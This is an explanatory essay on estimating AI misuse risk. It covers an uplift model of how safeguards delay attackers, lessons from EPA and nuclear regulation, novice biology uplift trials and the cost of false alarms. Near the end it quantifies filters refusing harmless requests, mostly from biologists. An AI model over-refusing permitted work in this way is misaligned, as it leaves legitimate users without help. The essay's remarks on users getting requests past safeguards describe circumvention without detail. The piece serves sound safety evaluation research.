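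Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* (1989), uses a similar point to defend cautious estimates. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, yet only about one home in five exceeded that level. So an estimate can be higher than most of the values people will encounter and still be no higher than the average. Finkel accepts that multiplying five cautious inputs together is very unlikely to give too low a result, but he argues that critics focus on how unlikely the extreme values are and forget how much harm they would do.

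Finkel also points out that assessors who exaggerate one source of exposure often leave out another. Assessments of contaminated water commonly ignored the chemicals people inhale while showering, and treated everyone as equally sensitive to cancer-causing substances. These omissions made the estimates too low for some or all of the population, and caution in other parts of the assessments may have offset them.

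The same can happen with AI. Suppose that a test overstates the risk from one route to harm by a factor of 3.5, but leaves out a second route that carries three times as much risk as the first. If the first route's true risk is 1, the test's estimate is 3.5 and the true total is 4. Correcting only the overstatement lowers the estimate to 1, which is much further from the true total. A developer should therefore look for missing routes before removing any caution, and calculate the slack separately for each route.

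### The uplift model

The 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues contains a model that turns these inputs into a yearly amount of expected harm. It covers novices who use an AI assistant on the developer's servers, and it counts only attempts on which a person spends more than two weeks. The developer works through it in this order:

1. Experts estimate *a*, the number of attempts each year, and *D*, the expected damage from each success.
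2. They estimate f(t), which describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt.
3. They estimate p_none(t), the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds if nobody deploys the assistant.
4. Using tests of what the assistant can do, they estimate p_pre(t), the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards. They also estimate *Q*, the number of harmful requests that such a user makes each day.
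5. The red team's results give E(r), the total time a user loses in getting r requests past the safeguards.
6. The developer combines the last two steps to find p_post(t), the chance of success with the safeguards in place.

The equation for the final step is:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

On the right, r/Q is the time a user takes to reach request number r without safeguards. On the left, the same user has made the same progress but has also lost time E(r). Safeguards therefore delay success without changing what the user can eventually achieve.

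Suppose a user makes two requests a day and has a 1% chance of success after 30 days and 60 requests. If each answer takes two hours to get past the safeguards, the user loses 120 hours, or 15 eight-hour days, and reaches the 1% chance on day 45. If each answer takes 20 hours, the user loses 150 days and reaches it on day 180. Taking ten times as long to get each answer therefore makes the whole project four times as long. The effect on the risk depends on how many people would give up between day 45 and day 180. If nearly everyone who tried was willing to spend years, even a very generous red team would add little slack.

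The yearly risk without the assistant is the number of attempts, times the damage from each success, times the average chance of success:

R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

The risk with the protected assistant uses the other success curve:

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integrals cover every length of time from zero upwards, and weight the chance of success at each length by how common that length is. The uplift is the difference between the two risks:

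U = R_post − R_none

The equation for R_none above corrects an error in the published paper, which prints p_pre where its definitions require p_none. A developer using the printed version would compare the protected assistant with an unprotected one. Because safeguards in this model can only slow users down, the calculated uplift could never be above zero, and every assistant would appear safe.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They acknowledge that some are false, but think a developer can make all of them cautious. Without that adjustment, any of the six can make the estimate too low, and three can also make it too high.

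| Assumption | How the risk estimate can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks | Too low if AI makes faster success possible |
| The number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year | Too low if AI encourages more people to try; too high if safeguards put people off |
| Each attempt is independent | Too low if attackers learn from one another |
| AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt needs | Too low if AI also makes an attack more damaging; too high if it also helps defenders |
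| Users make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | Too high if refusals make them give up; too low if they can quickly find the answers elsewhere |
| Users need a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more | Too low if extra answers would speed them up |

A developer can easily misjudge which values of *Q*, the number of requests a day, are cautious. Clymer and colleagues recommend an upper bound. That is cautious when the developer tests how quickly it fixes weaknesses, because a user who can benefit from many answers before the next fix is more dangerous. But in the equation for p_post, a higher *Q* lowers the risk if everything else stays the same, because a user who needs four answers a day instead of two has to get twice as many requests past the safeguards and loses more time. The developer should therefore try both low and high values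 of *Q*.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to compare a pessimistic test with a realistic one. Of 100 attempts a year, 70 are short, 25 are medium and 5 are long. The two tests differ only in the assumed time a user loses to the safeguards, which changes the chance of success.

| Length of attempt | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | With AI, pessimistic test | With AI, realistic test |
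|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 70 | 0% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Medium | 25 | 0.1% | 0.45% | 0.2% |
| Long | 5 | 1% | 2.8% | 1.6% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.075** | **0.316** | **0.144** |
| **Successes added by AI** | | | **0.24** | **0.07** |

To get the expected successes, the developer multiplies the number of attempts of each length by their chance of success and adds the results. The pessimistic test gives 70 × 0.0009 + 25 × 0.0045 + 5 × 0.028, or about 0.316 successes a year. Subtracting the 0.075 that would happen anyway leaves about 0.24 added successes a year, or about one every four years. The realistic test gives 0.07 added successes a year, or about one every 14 years.

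The slack is a factor of 3.5, or 0.17 successes a year. If the developer's limit for release is 0.1 added successes a year, the assistant fails the pessimistic test and passes the realistic one. The slack changes the decision only because the limit lies between the two results. With a limit of 0.3 the assistant would pass both tests, and with a limit of 0.05 it would fail both, so in either case the developer wouldn't need to measure the slack more precisely.

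The slack looks smaller if the developer forgets to subtract the risk that exists without AI, because this background risk is the same in both tests. The pessimistic test gives 2.2 times as many total successes as the realistic one, but 3.5 times as many successes added by AI. Subtracting the background risk also makes the slack sensitive to it. If the chance of success for a long attempt without AI were 1.4% instead of 1%, with the other chances unchanged, the slack would be 4.5. If it were 0.5%, the slack would be 2.8.

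The realistic result also needs a range before anyone relies on it. The best guess for the number of attempts was 100 a year, with a realistic range of 40 to 150. The assistant adds about 0.03 successes a year at 40 attempts, which is well within the limit, but just over 0.1 at 150, which fails. It therefore passes only if there are fewer than about 145 attempts a year, so a developer who wants to release it should first look for evidence on the number of attempts.

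The inventory's damage figure was also cautious, but that doesn't affect this decision because the limit is on the number of successes, not the dollar damage. If the limit were in dollars, the pessimistic estimate would be about $480 million a year, at $2 billion per success. The realistic estimate, at $1 billion per success, would be $69 million a year, so the slack would double to 7.

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with very uncertain inputs, and advise caution wherever a conclusion depends on its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. It is especially useful for finding slack, because an error that changes both runs by the same proportion cancels out of the ratio of their results, though it still affects a comparison of either result with the limit.

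### Compounded caution in toxic chemicals

Environmental regulators argued over these problems long before AI developers faced them. EPA's cautious estimates gave people extra protection, including from exposures that assessors had left out. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that the estimates could also make the public less safe, because they exaggerated some risks more than others.

Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but an assessor overstates the risk from A by a factor of two and the risk from B by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who can control only one of them will choose the wrong one. If the substances are substitutes, such as two pesticides, banning B will make people use more of A.

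Something close to this happened in 1985, when EPA proposed to reduce the lead in petrol. Critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers who breathed more than 1,000 times the usual concentration. It had estimated the lead risk only from harm that studies had found at or near everyday levels, and its figures for heart disease covered only white men aged 40 to 59. These differences heavily biased the comparison towards keeping the lead. EPA went ahead partly because the lead risk was large enough to outweigh even the exaggerated benzene risk.

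An AI company could make the same mistake when it divides its safety staff between two dangers. If it tests biology with experts who know the answers and cybersecurity with ordinary users, biology may look more urgent only because its test has more slack. The company should compare the realistic estimates, or at least make the two tests about equally pessimistic.

Stating a policy clearly doesn't prevent the problem if the detailed instructions add more caution. Burmaster and Harris's *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993) describes an example from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. EPA had set an acceptable cancer risk after a clean-up and decided that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a higher risk. It then issued guidance that combined so many cautious assumptions that clean-ups had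 to be far more protective than its own policy required, at an extra cost that nobody had openly approved. One assumption, according to GAO's *Risk Assessment Process and Issues* (1993), was that people might one day live on the contaminated land.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to base decisions on expected risk. People who especially fear cancer could give more weight to preventing it, but they shouldn't pretend it is more likely. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could set a very low limit for catastrophic harm and still estimate the risk as accurately as possible. Anyone who disagreed with the limit could then see it and argue about it.

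Finkel feared that regulators would remove caution piece by piece and end up with estimates that were too low. EPA had recently proposed to lower its estimate of how strongly methylene chloride, a solvent, causes cancer by a factor of nine. Government researchers calculated that if EPA wanted a 95th-percentile estimate, it should have raised the figure by half. Finkel also cites a comparison of animal and human data, which were available for only about two dozen substances. The cautious method agreed fairly well on average with the cancers that people developed, even though its individual steps looked excessive.

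In 1994, a National Academies committee discussed whether the EPA should prefer plausible but cautious assumptions or the estimate most likely to be true, but reached no consensus. Its report included an appendix for each side. Finkel's *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994) argued for plausible but cautious assumptions. The reply, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, favoured the best available science and central estimates.

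Both Finkel and his opponents wanted assessors to show the full range of possible risks and how likely each is. A decision maker could then choose how cautious to be. Finkel warned that such analyses are expensive and hard to explain, and that interested parties can subtly manipulate them. An AI developer is an interested party, so it should fix the ranges before it sees whether the model passes.

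### The nuclear industry's move to realistic estimates

US nuclear regulators made this change in 1988. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, an emergency system has to cool the core before the metal casing around the fuel exceeds 2,200°F. Since 1974, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had required power companies to calculate how hot the casing would get using deliberately cautious methods. Years of research then showed that the real temperature would be much lower than these methods predicted.

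The new rule, which the NRC published in the Federal Register (1988), let companies either keep the old method or use a realistic model, estimate how wrong it might be, and show a high probability that the temperature would stay below the limit. The NRC had already accepted the 95th percentile as high enough. The limit did not change. Companies that chose the new method applied their caution once, to the final temperature, so regulators could see how much they had added.

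The NRC expected some plants to produce up to about 5% more power, worth between $18 million and $127 million per plant over time. Others could save several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs. Companies could also arrange the fuel to reduce radiation damage to the reactor vessel. *Proposed Revision of the ECCS Rule Contained in 10 CFR 50.46* (1988), by the NRC's outside advisers on reactor safety, called the safety advantages "substantial". The NRC also considered them substantial, though hard to quantify, and expected the net effect to vary from plant to plant. It considered a large break so unlikely that the choice of method made little difference to the public's risk.

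Critics feared that companies would use up a safety margin to save money. One argued that the rule was illegal because it was only about costs, and that there was nothing wrong with large margins. The NRC replied that large margins had served the public well in 1974, when nobody knew much about how the cooling systems would perform, but that margins should shrink as knowledge improves. It added that unnecessary margins can divert money from uses that would do more for safety.

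Another worry was that nobody had fully tested the new way of estimating uncertainty. The advisers supported the rule but noted that the NRC had not yet demonstrated its method for the later stage of an accident, when water refills the core. One of them, Harold Lewis, complained that the method's designers were confusing uncertainty with a probability distribution, and thought they needed help from professional statisticians. He considered this unusually important because the estimated uncertainty would now determine the size of the safety margin. With a realistic estimate, underestimating the uncertainty makes that margin too small.

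Old cautious assumptions can also hide mistakes. Research had shown that the approved Dougall-Rohsenow formula for heat transfer sometimes overstated how well water would cool the fuel. The NRC let companies keep using it in their existing calculations because the other assumptions were cautious enough to make up for the error. But if a company made changes that lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more, it could no longer use the formula where it gave unsafe results.

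AI developers should similarly fix any known errors that make a system look safer than it is before they remove a large amount of caution from a test. For example, a grader that misses some harmful answers may do little damage while expert testers exaggerate the risk by a factor of ten. If the developer then adjusts the results to reflect novices, the same grader could lead it to overlook a real danger.

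The NRC also stopped companies from hiding errors that cancelled out. A company had to report within 30 days if its changes and corrections added up to more than 50°F, counting increases and decreases alike. Two errors of 40°F in opposite directions would leave the result unchanged but count as 80°F. A developer that keeps its risk inventory in the same way would notice when its estimate is stable only because large corrections cancelled out, which is a sign that it doesn't yet understand the risk well.

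Nuclear regulators could compare their models with years of experiments, including a full-scale test, which AI developers mostly can't do. Even so, NRC (1999) reported that most evaluations of emergency cooling still used the older method. The 1988 rule allowed this for any plant that didn't need relief from its operating restrictions, since a plant that passes a cautious test gains little from paying for a realistic one.

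## Checking a proxy against more realistic trials

AI researchers have come closest to running such experiments in biology. They give volunteers harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, let half the volunteers use AI, and compare the two groups. A developer can then compare the results with those from testing the model alone.

One widely cited test of the model alone is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Luca Righetti of METR recounts in a February 2026 post that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on questions in their own specialities. A developer using this benchmark as a rule-out test would have cleared a model that did clearly worse than the experts. o3 scored too high to be cleared, which left open whether an untrained person could use its answers to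 do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

Experts wrote the benchmark's questions in technical language. A novice whose experiment fails may not know what went wrong or how to describe it, so the benchmark could greatly overstate how much the model would help a novice. It could also understate that help, because the model gets one attempt at each question, while a person can question several models for hours and compare their answers.

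### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with either several AI models or only the internet. Novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with the internet but no AI had also attempted four of the task sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

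Accuracy was still low, at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, according to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the work. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, somewhat below 4.16.) A novice who gets five answers in six wrong isn't ready to run a laboratory, although the questions were hard enough that experts often did worse. Much of the evidence also comes from just ten participants, who did all six sets of written questions, alternating between AI and no AI.

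The UK AI Security Institute got a similar result when it asked non-experts to write instructions for recovering a virus. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that people with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with people who had only the internet. The news site Transformer, in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, reported that AI made success almost five times more likely, but odds and probabilities are different. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is only 2.7 times as likely. A developer who treats an odds ratio like this one as a ratio of probabilities in a risk estimate will unintentionally overstate the risk.

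### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carried over to physical work. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. In the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks in a real laboratory, four hours a day for eight weeks. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) were chosen to represent the main skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

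Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a list that included useless ones. The scientists who assessed their work didn't know which group each sample came from.

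The success rates below come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the paper itself.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

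Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began: whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Five people did so without AI, and four did so with AI. Neither this difference nor any difference on a single task was statistically significant, though the difference for growing cells came close. The AI group finished that task about six days sooner.

The AI group did look better on partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached every step except the last one in assembling DNA. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, without helping many more of them finish in the time they had.

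### What nine successes can show

There were only nine successes, so one or two people could reverse the result. If two more members of the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8%.

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large, but the tasks turned out to be far harder than expected. If AI had really raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. If AI had raised it to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%. The trial therefore can't rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate.

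It can still rule out a very large one. The planners expected 40.4% of the AI group to finish, which would have been about 31 people. Only four did, and bad luck can't plausibly explain so large a gap.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have cut that chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

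These figures allow a rough calculation of slack. A developer with no laboratory results might have used the 4.16 ratio for accuracy on computer tasks as an estimate for laboratory success, although the two are different. After subtracting the success novices would have had without AI, the computer tasks suggest that AI adds 316% to their chances, while the central laboratory estimate is 42%. The computer tasks would then overstate AI's contribution by a factor of about 7.5. At the top of the laboratory range, the factor would be only about 2, and if AI gave no help, it would have no limit. The computer tasks were therefore a pessimistic proxy for laboratory work with mid-2025 models, but the size of the overstatement is still unknown.

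Low completion rates have limited trials in other fields as well. RAND, a research organisation, asked people at several skill levels to carry out three simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, and half of the participants had AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports mostly insignificant effects, but nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. When almost everyone fails a task, a trial can detect only a large improvement.

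### How far the result moved the forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the laboratory results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
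|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated what novices could do without help. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, which is close to what Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks after pooling the data. The superforecasters' percentages were the most accurate, but they expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, so both patterns are tentative. Still, experts can make a risk estimate too pessimistic by overestimating what novices can do without help, even when their estimate of the AI's effect is reasonable.

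The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, one that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%. After learning the results, 65 of them answered again, and the median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

The outbreak forecast covered every human cause, including laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, but the trial was evidence about only one of them, novices using AI. The forecast could therefore reasonably fall by only a third, even though the success rate with AI was about a fifth of what the median forecaster had expected. Suppose, for illustration, that novices with AI accounted for 40% of the initial 0.3%. Dividing their share by five would remove 32% of the total and leave about 0.2%. Under the same assumption, the total could not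 have fallen below 0.18% even if the trial had shown that novices with AI posed no danger.

In general, if a share *s* of the risk depends on an input, and a better test shows that the input is *k* times smaller than the proxy implied, the total risk falls by this fraction:

s × (1 − 1/k)

Before paying for a more realistic test, a developer should work out *s*, the share of the total estimated risk that the proxy covers. If that share is a tenth, correcting a proxy that overstates its part of the risk by a factor of five lowers the total estimate by only 8%.

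Other answers in the survey fit this reading. Forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded in a future repeat of the trial, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. The forecast risk therefore rose just over fourfold for a tenfold rise in laboratory success. The trial also tested mid-2025 models, while the question was about 2028, so forecasters who expected AI to improve had good reason to change their forecasts only slightly.

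The small change in the forecast is misleading for a decision about release, which should depend on the risk that the model adds. In the illustration, the total risk falls by a third, while the part that comes from novices with AI falls by four-fifths.

### Why the trial may understate the danger

Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI in the real world. Several features of this trial could have made AI look less useful than it would be to a determined attacker.

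Many participants used the models poorly. They had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though photographs of failed experiments could have helped them ask what went wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An attacker with a year to work would have time to get better at using the models. However, the data provide only limited support for poor use as an explanation of the results, because participants who used the models more or uploaded more pictures didn't do significantly better at growing cells. These estimates are imprecise, and they are based on how much participants used the models, not how well.

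The computer-based tasks provide stronger evidence that users limited what the models could achieve. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models working alone often beat novices with AI help, so some novices must have ignored or misused good advice. If novices would do better by handing the whole problem to the model, a trial in which they make their own decisions underestimates what someone could achieve by following the model's instructions. That person would still need to do the physical work.

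Bad advice was also a problem. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what they found in the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so a lack of manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

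Many of the 56 had asked for several materials, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. The twelve successes amount to 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56. If a better model had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. The true figure would probably be lower, since people who avoided the models' mistakes may also have been better at laboratory work.

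The trial was also short, with 39 sessions totaling 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in weeks without supervision and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. If they are right, inexperience would delay but not stop an attacker who needs only the basic skills. The trial partly supports this, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher.

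Other features made the trial easier than a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to buy anything, hide anything or fear arrest. They never had to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues had also simplified some tasks, particularly the DNA one. Half of the participants were studying biology or a related science. The models had no safety filters, but this may matter less than it seems, because about 90% of the participants in the computer-based tasks reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the safeguards on the models they used.

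These two sets of errors don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different quantities. An equipped laboratory raises the success rate both with and without AI, so it mostly affects how often attacks succeed. Poor use of the models lowers success only in the AI group, so it directly reduces the measured uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

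### Whether to test novices or experts

A trial of novices can also miss the people who would gain most. An expert knows what to ask, notices a wrong answer and may need help with only one part of a project. If so, a new model will help experts before it helps novices, and a developer that waits for novices to succeed will learn of the risk late. Some attackers already have training and access. US investigators blamed the anthrax letters of 2001, for example, on a government biodefence scientist.

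The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. Suppose a country of 100 million people has 100,000 trained biologists, and one person in a million, trained or not, would try to cause a pandemic. The expected number of attackers is then about 100 untrained and 0.1 trained. The trained group would contribute as much risk only if each trained attacker were about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as an untrained one.

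If novices have a 5% chance of success, trained people can't be a thousand times more likely to succeed, because no chance can exceed 100%. But 5% was the success rate for three simplified tasks in a supplied laboratory. If an untrained person's chance of completing a real attack were one in 100,000, a trained person would need a chance of only one in 100 to match the larger untrained group. The dispute therefore depends largely on how close to zero the novice's chance is, and a trial in which most people fail at the first few tasks can't show this. The comparison also assumes that trained people are no more likely to try.

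There is little direct evidence on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says only that the effect may depend on a person's existing expertise. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on growing cells, but they had excluded anyone with much experience. In its cyberattack trial, RAND found limited evidence that novices gained more than skilled participants. A developer that cares about both novice and expert attackers has to test both, and shouldn't treat a reassuring result for novices as reassuring about experts.

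### Which way newer models point

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. The indirect evidence mostly suggests that a repeat would find a larger effect.

The most relevant evidence comes from the trial's own records. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. Novices write many such questions, so both changes should help them in particular.

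Results on written tasks have already shifted in this direction. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that OpenAI tested whether GPT-4, a 2023 model, helped 100 people plan how to create a biological threat, and found at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant. An early RAND exercise found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. Zhang and colleagues measured their fourfold improvement with models from 2025. The tasks differed, so this isn't a clean trend, but laboratory results could later shift in a similar way.

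In September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This is a company's assessment of its own model, not a laboratory trial with people, but it describes a far more useful assistant than the one the 2025 participants seem to have had. Transformer reports that the AI Security Institute has also found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have AI. Without the success rate of people who had no AI, we can't tell how much of that success was due to the models.

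AI agents are still weak at laboratory judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's actual decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint was enough to show they had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply that hint but a novice probably couldn't, which somewhat supports the view that experts will benefit first.

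After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected slow progress. Their median forecast for the AI group's success was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made those forecasts before SecureBio and RAND showed how much of the failure came from bad advice. Given that finding, 7% looks low for 2026 models, though the forecasters had just seen their earlier forecasts turn out much too high.

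### Designing the next trial

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Companies released four new frontier models during the trial. They typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so running a trial like this before every release isn't feasible.

Righetti instead proposes running trials regularly, about every six months to begin with. Developers would still test each new model on benchmarks, and each trial would cover several models at once and show how well the benchmarks predict what people can do. He also suggests that a continuous version could recruit new participants as new models appear. In the uplift model, each trial would give the developer a new estimate of the slack to apply to benchmark results over the next few months. Without that estimate, the benchmarks can't rule anything out once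 every new model beats the experts.

The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million. A benchmark is cheap to run again on a new model, but within months new models are often too capable for it to be informative. Much of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another AI model is relatively simple once the participants have been recruited. Righetti thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since four people had to work on this trial for more than a year.

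The number of participants a trial needs depends heavily on what it measures. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, and about 1,640 to detect a 1.4-fold rise from 6.6%. But if half of the unaided group could already do the task, 90 people per group would be enough to detect a 1.4-fold rise. A trial should therefore record success at intermediate steps as well as at the whole project, and a pilot should check that the success rates aren't close to 0% or 100%. Success at intermediate steps is still a proxy, because someone who gets further may never finish the project.

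Trials with experts need a different design, because there are few experts and their skills vary widely. Each expert could do one task with AI and a similar one without it, so that their results with AI are compared with their own results without it. Half of them would start with AI. The two tasks would have to be equally hard, and practice on the first must not help much with the second.

Trials can also compare one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with the newer model reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, which is 1.8 times as fast. The same method in a biology laboratory would show whether the benefit to users was growing, and it would stay useful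 once hardly anyone works without AI. It wouldn't show how much AI adds over the internet alone, so a series of trials would still occasionally need a group without AI.

Before each trial, the organisers should record what they expect each group to achieve, as Hong and colleagues and the forecasters did. Without those forecasts, people might have thought the internet group's low success rate was widely expected, when most of the experts had got it wrong. The participants should also resemble the attackers in the developer's risk estimate, and should have enough practice using AI to rule out inexperience, the most obvious reason to doubt a low result.

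Righetti limits his proposal to releases that a company can at least partly reverse, where a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The developer of an open-weight model would have to get the trial results before release or rely on the pessimistic proxy until they arrived.

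## Counting what a false alarm costs

A $1.9 million laboratory trial is worth paying for if it prevents a false alarm that would have cost $50 million, but not one that would have cost $500,000. The developer therefore needs a rough estimate of the alarm's cost before it pays for better evidence. That cost is the difference between what happens after the alarm and what would have happened without it. If the developer would have installed a filter anyway, the cost of the filter doesn't count.

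| Cost | How to measure it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | Share of refused requests that reviewers judge harmless, by field of work | Users |
| Computing for filters and monitors | Extra computing, as a share of the computing they cover | The developer, or customers if prices rise |
| Researchers locked out | Waiting times, rejected applications, and projects that people dropped | Researchers, and anyone their work would have helped |
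| Releases delayed or withheld | Length of the delay, times the new model's advantage over the best alternative | Users and the developer |
| Security work | Staff hours and idle computers | The developer |
| Safety staff moved from other threats | Extra risk from the work they postponed | People exposed to those threats |
| Lost credibility | How often and how quickly people act on warnings, before and after empty ones | Anyone a later warning should protect |

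The company's accounts show what it spends on computing and security work. The other costs fall at least partly on outsiders, so the company will miss them unless it looks for them.

### Refusals and computing

The best figures on filters come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers. They raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 2026 successor, by Cunningham and colleagues, refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic put its extra computing at about 1%. Most of the reduction in computing came from screening in two stages. A check that uses little computing screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more.

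At those rates, the older filters refuse about 3,800 of every million requests and the newer ones about 500. Some of the refused requests are probably real attempts at misuse, so neither number is a count of false alarms. To estimate the number of false alarms, the developer needs people to read a sample of the refusals.

An average over all traffic also hides which users get refused. Suppose that biology questions make up 1% of requests and that all the refusals fall on them. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% then means that 5% of biology questions are refused, and a biologist who asks 20 separate questions has about a 64% chance of at least one refusal. With the older filters, 38% of biology questions would have been refused. A developer that reports only the overall rate could honestly call its filter almost unnoticeable even if biologists find the model unusable.

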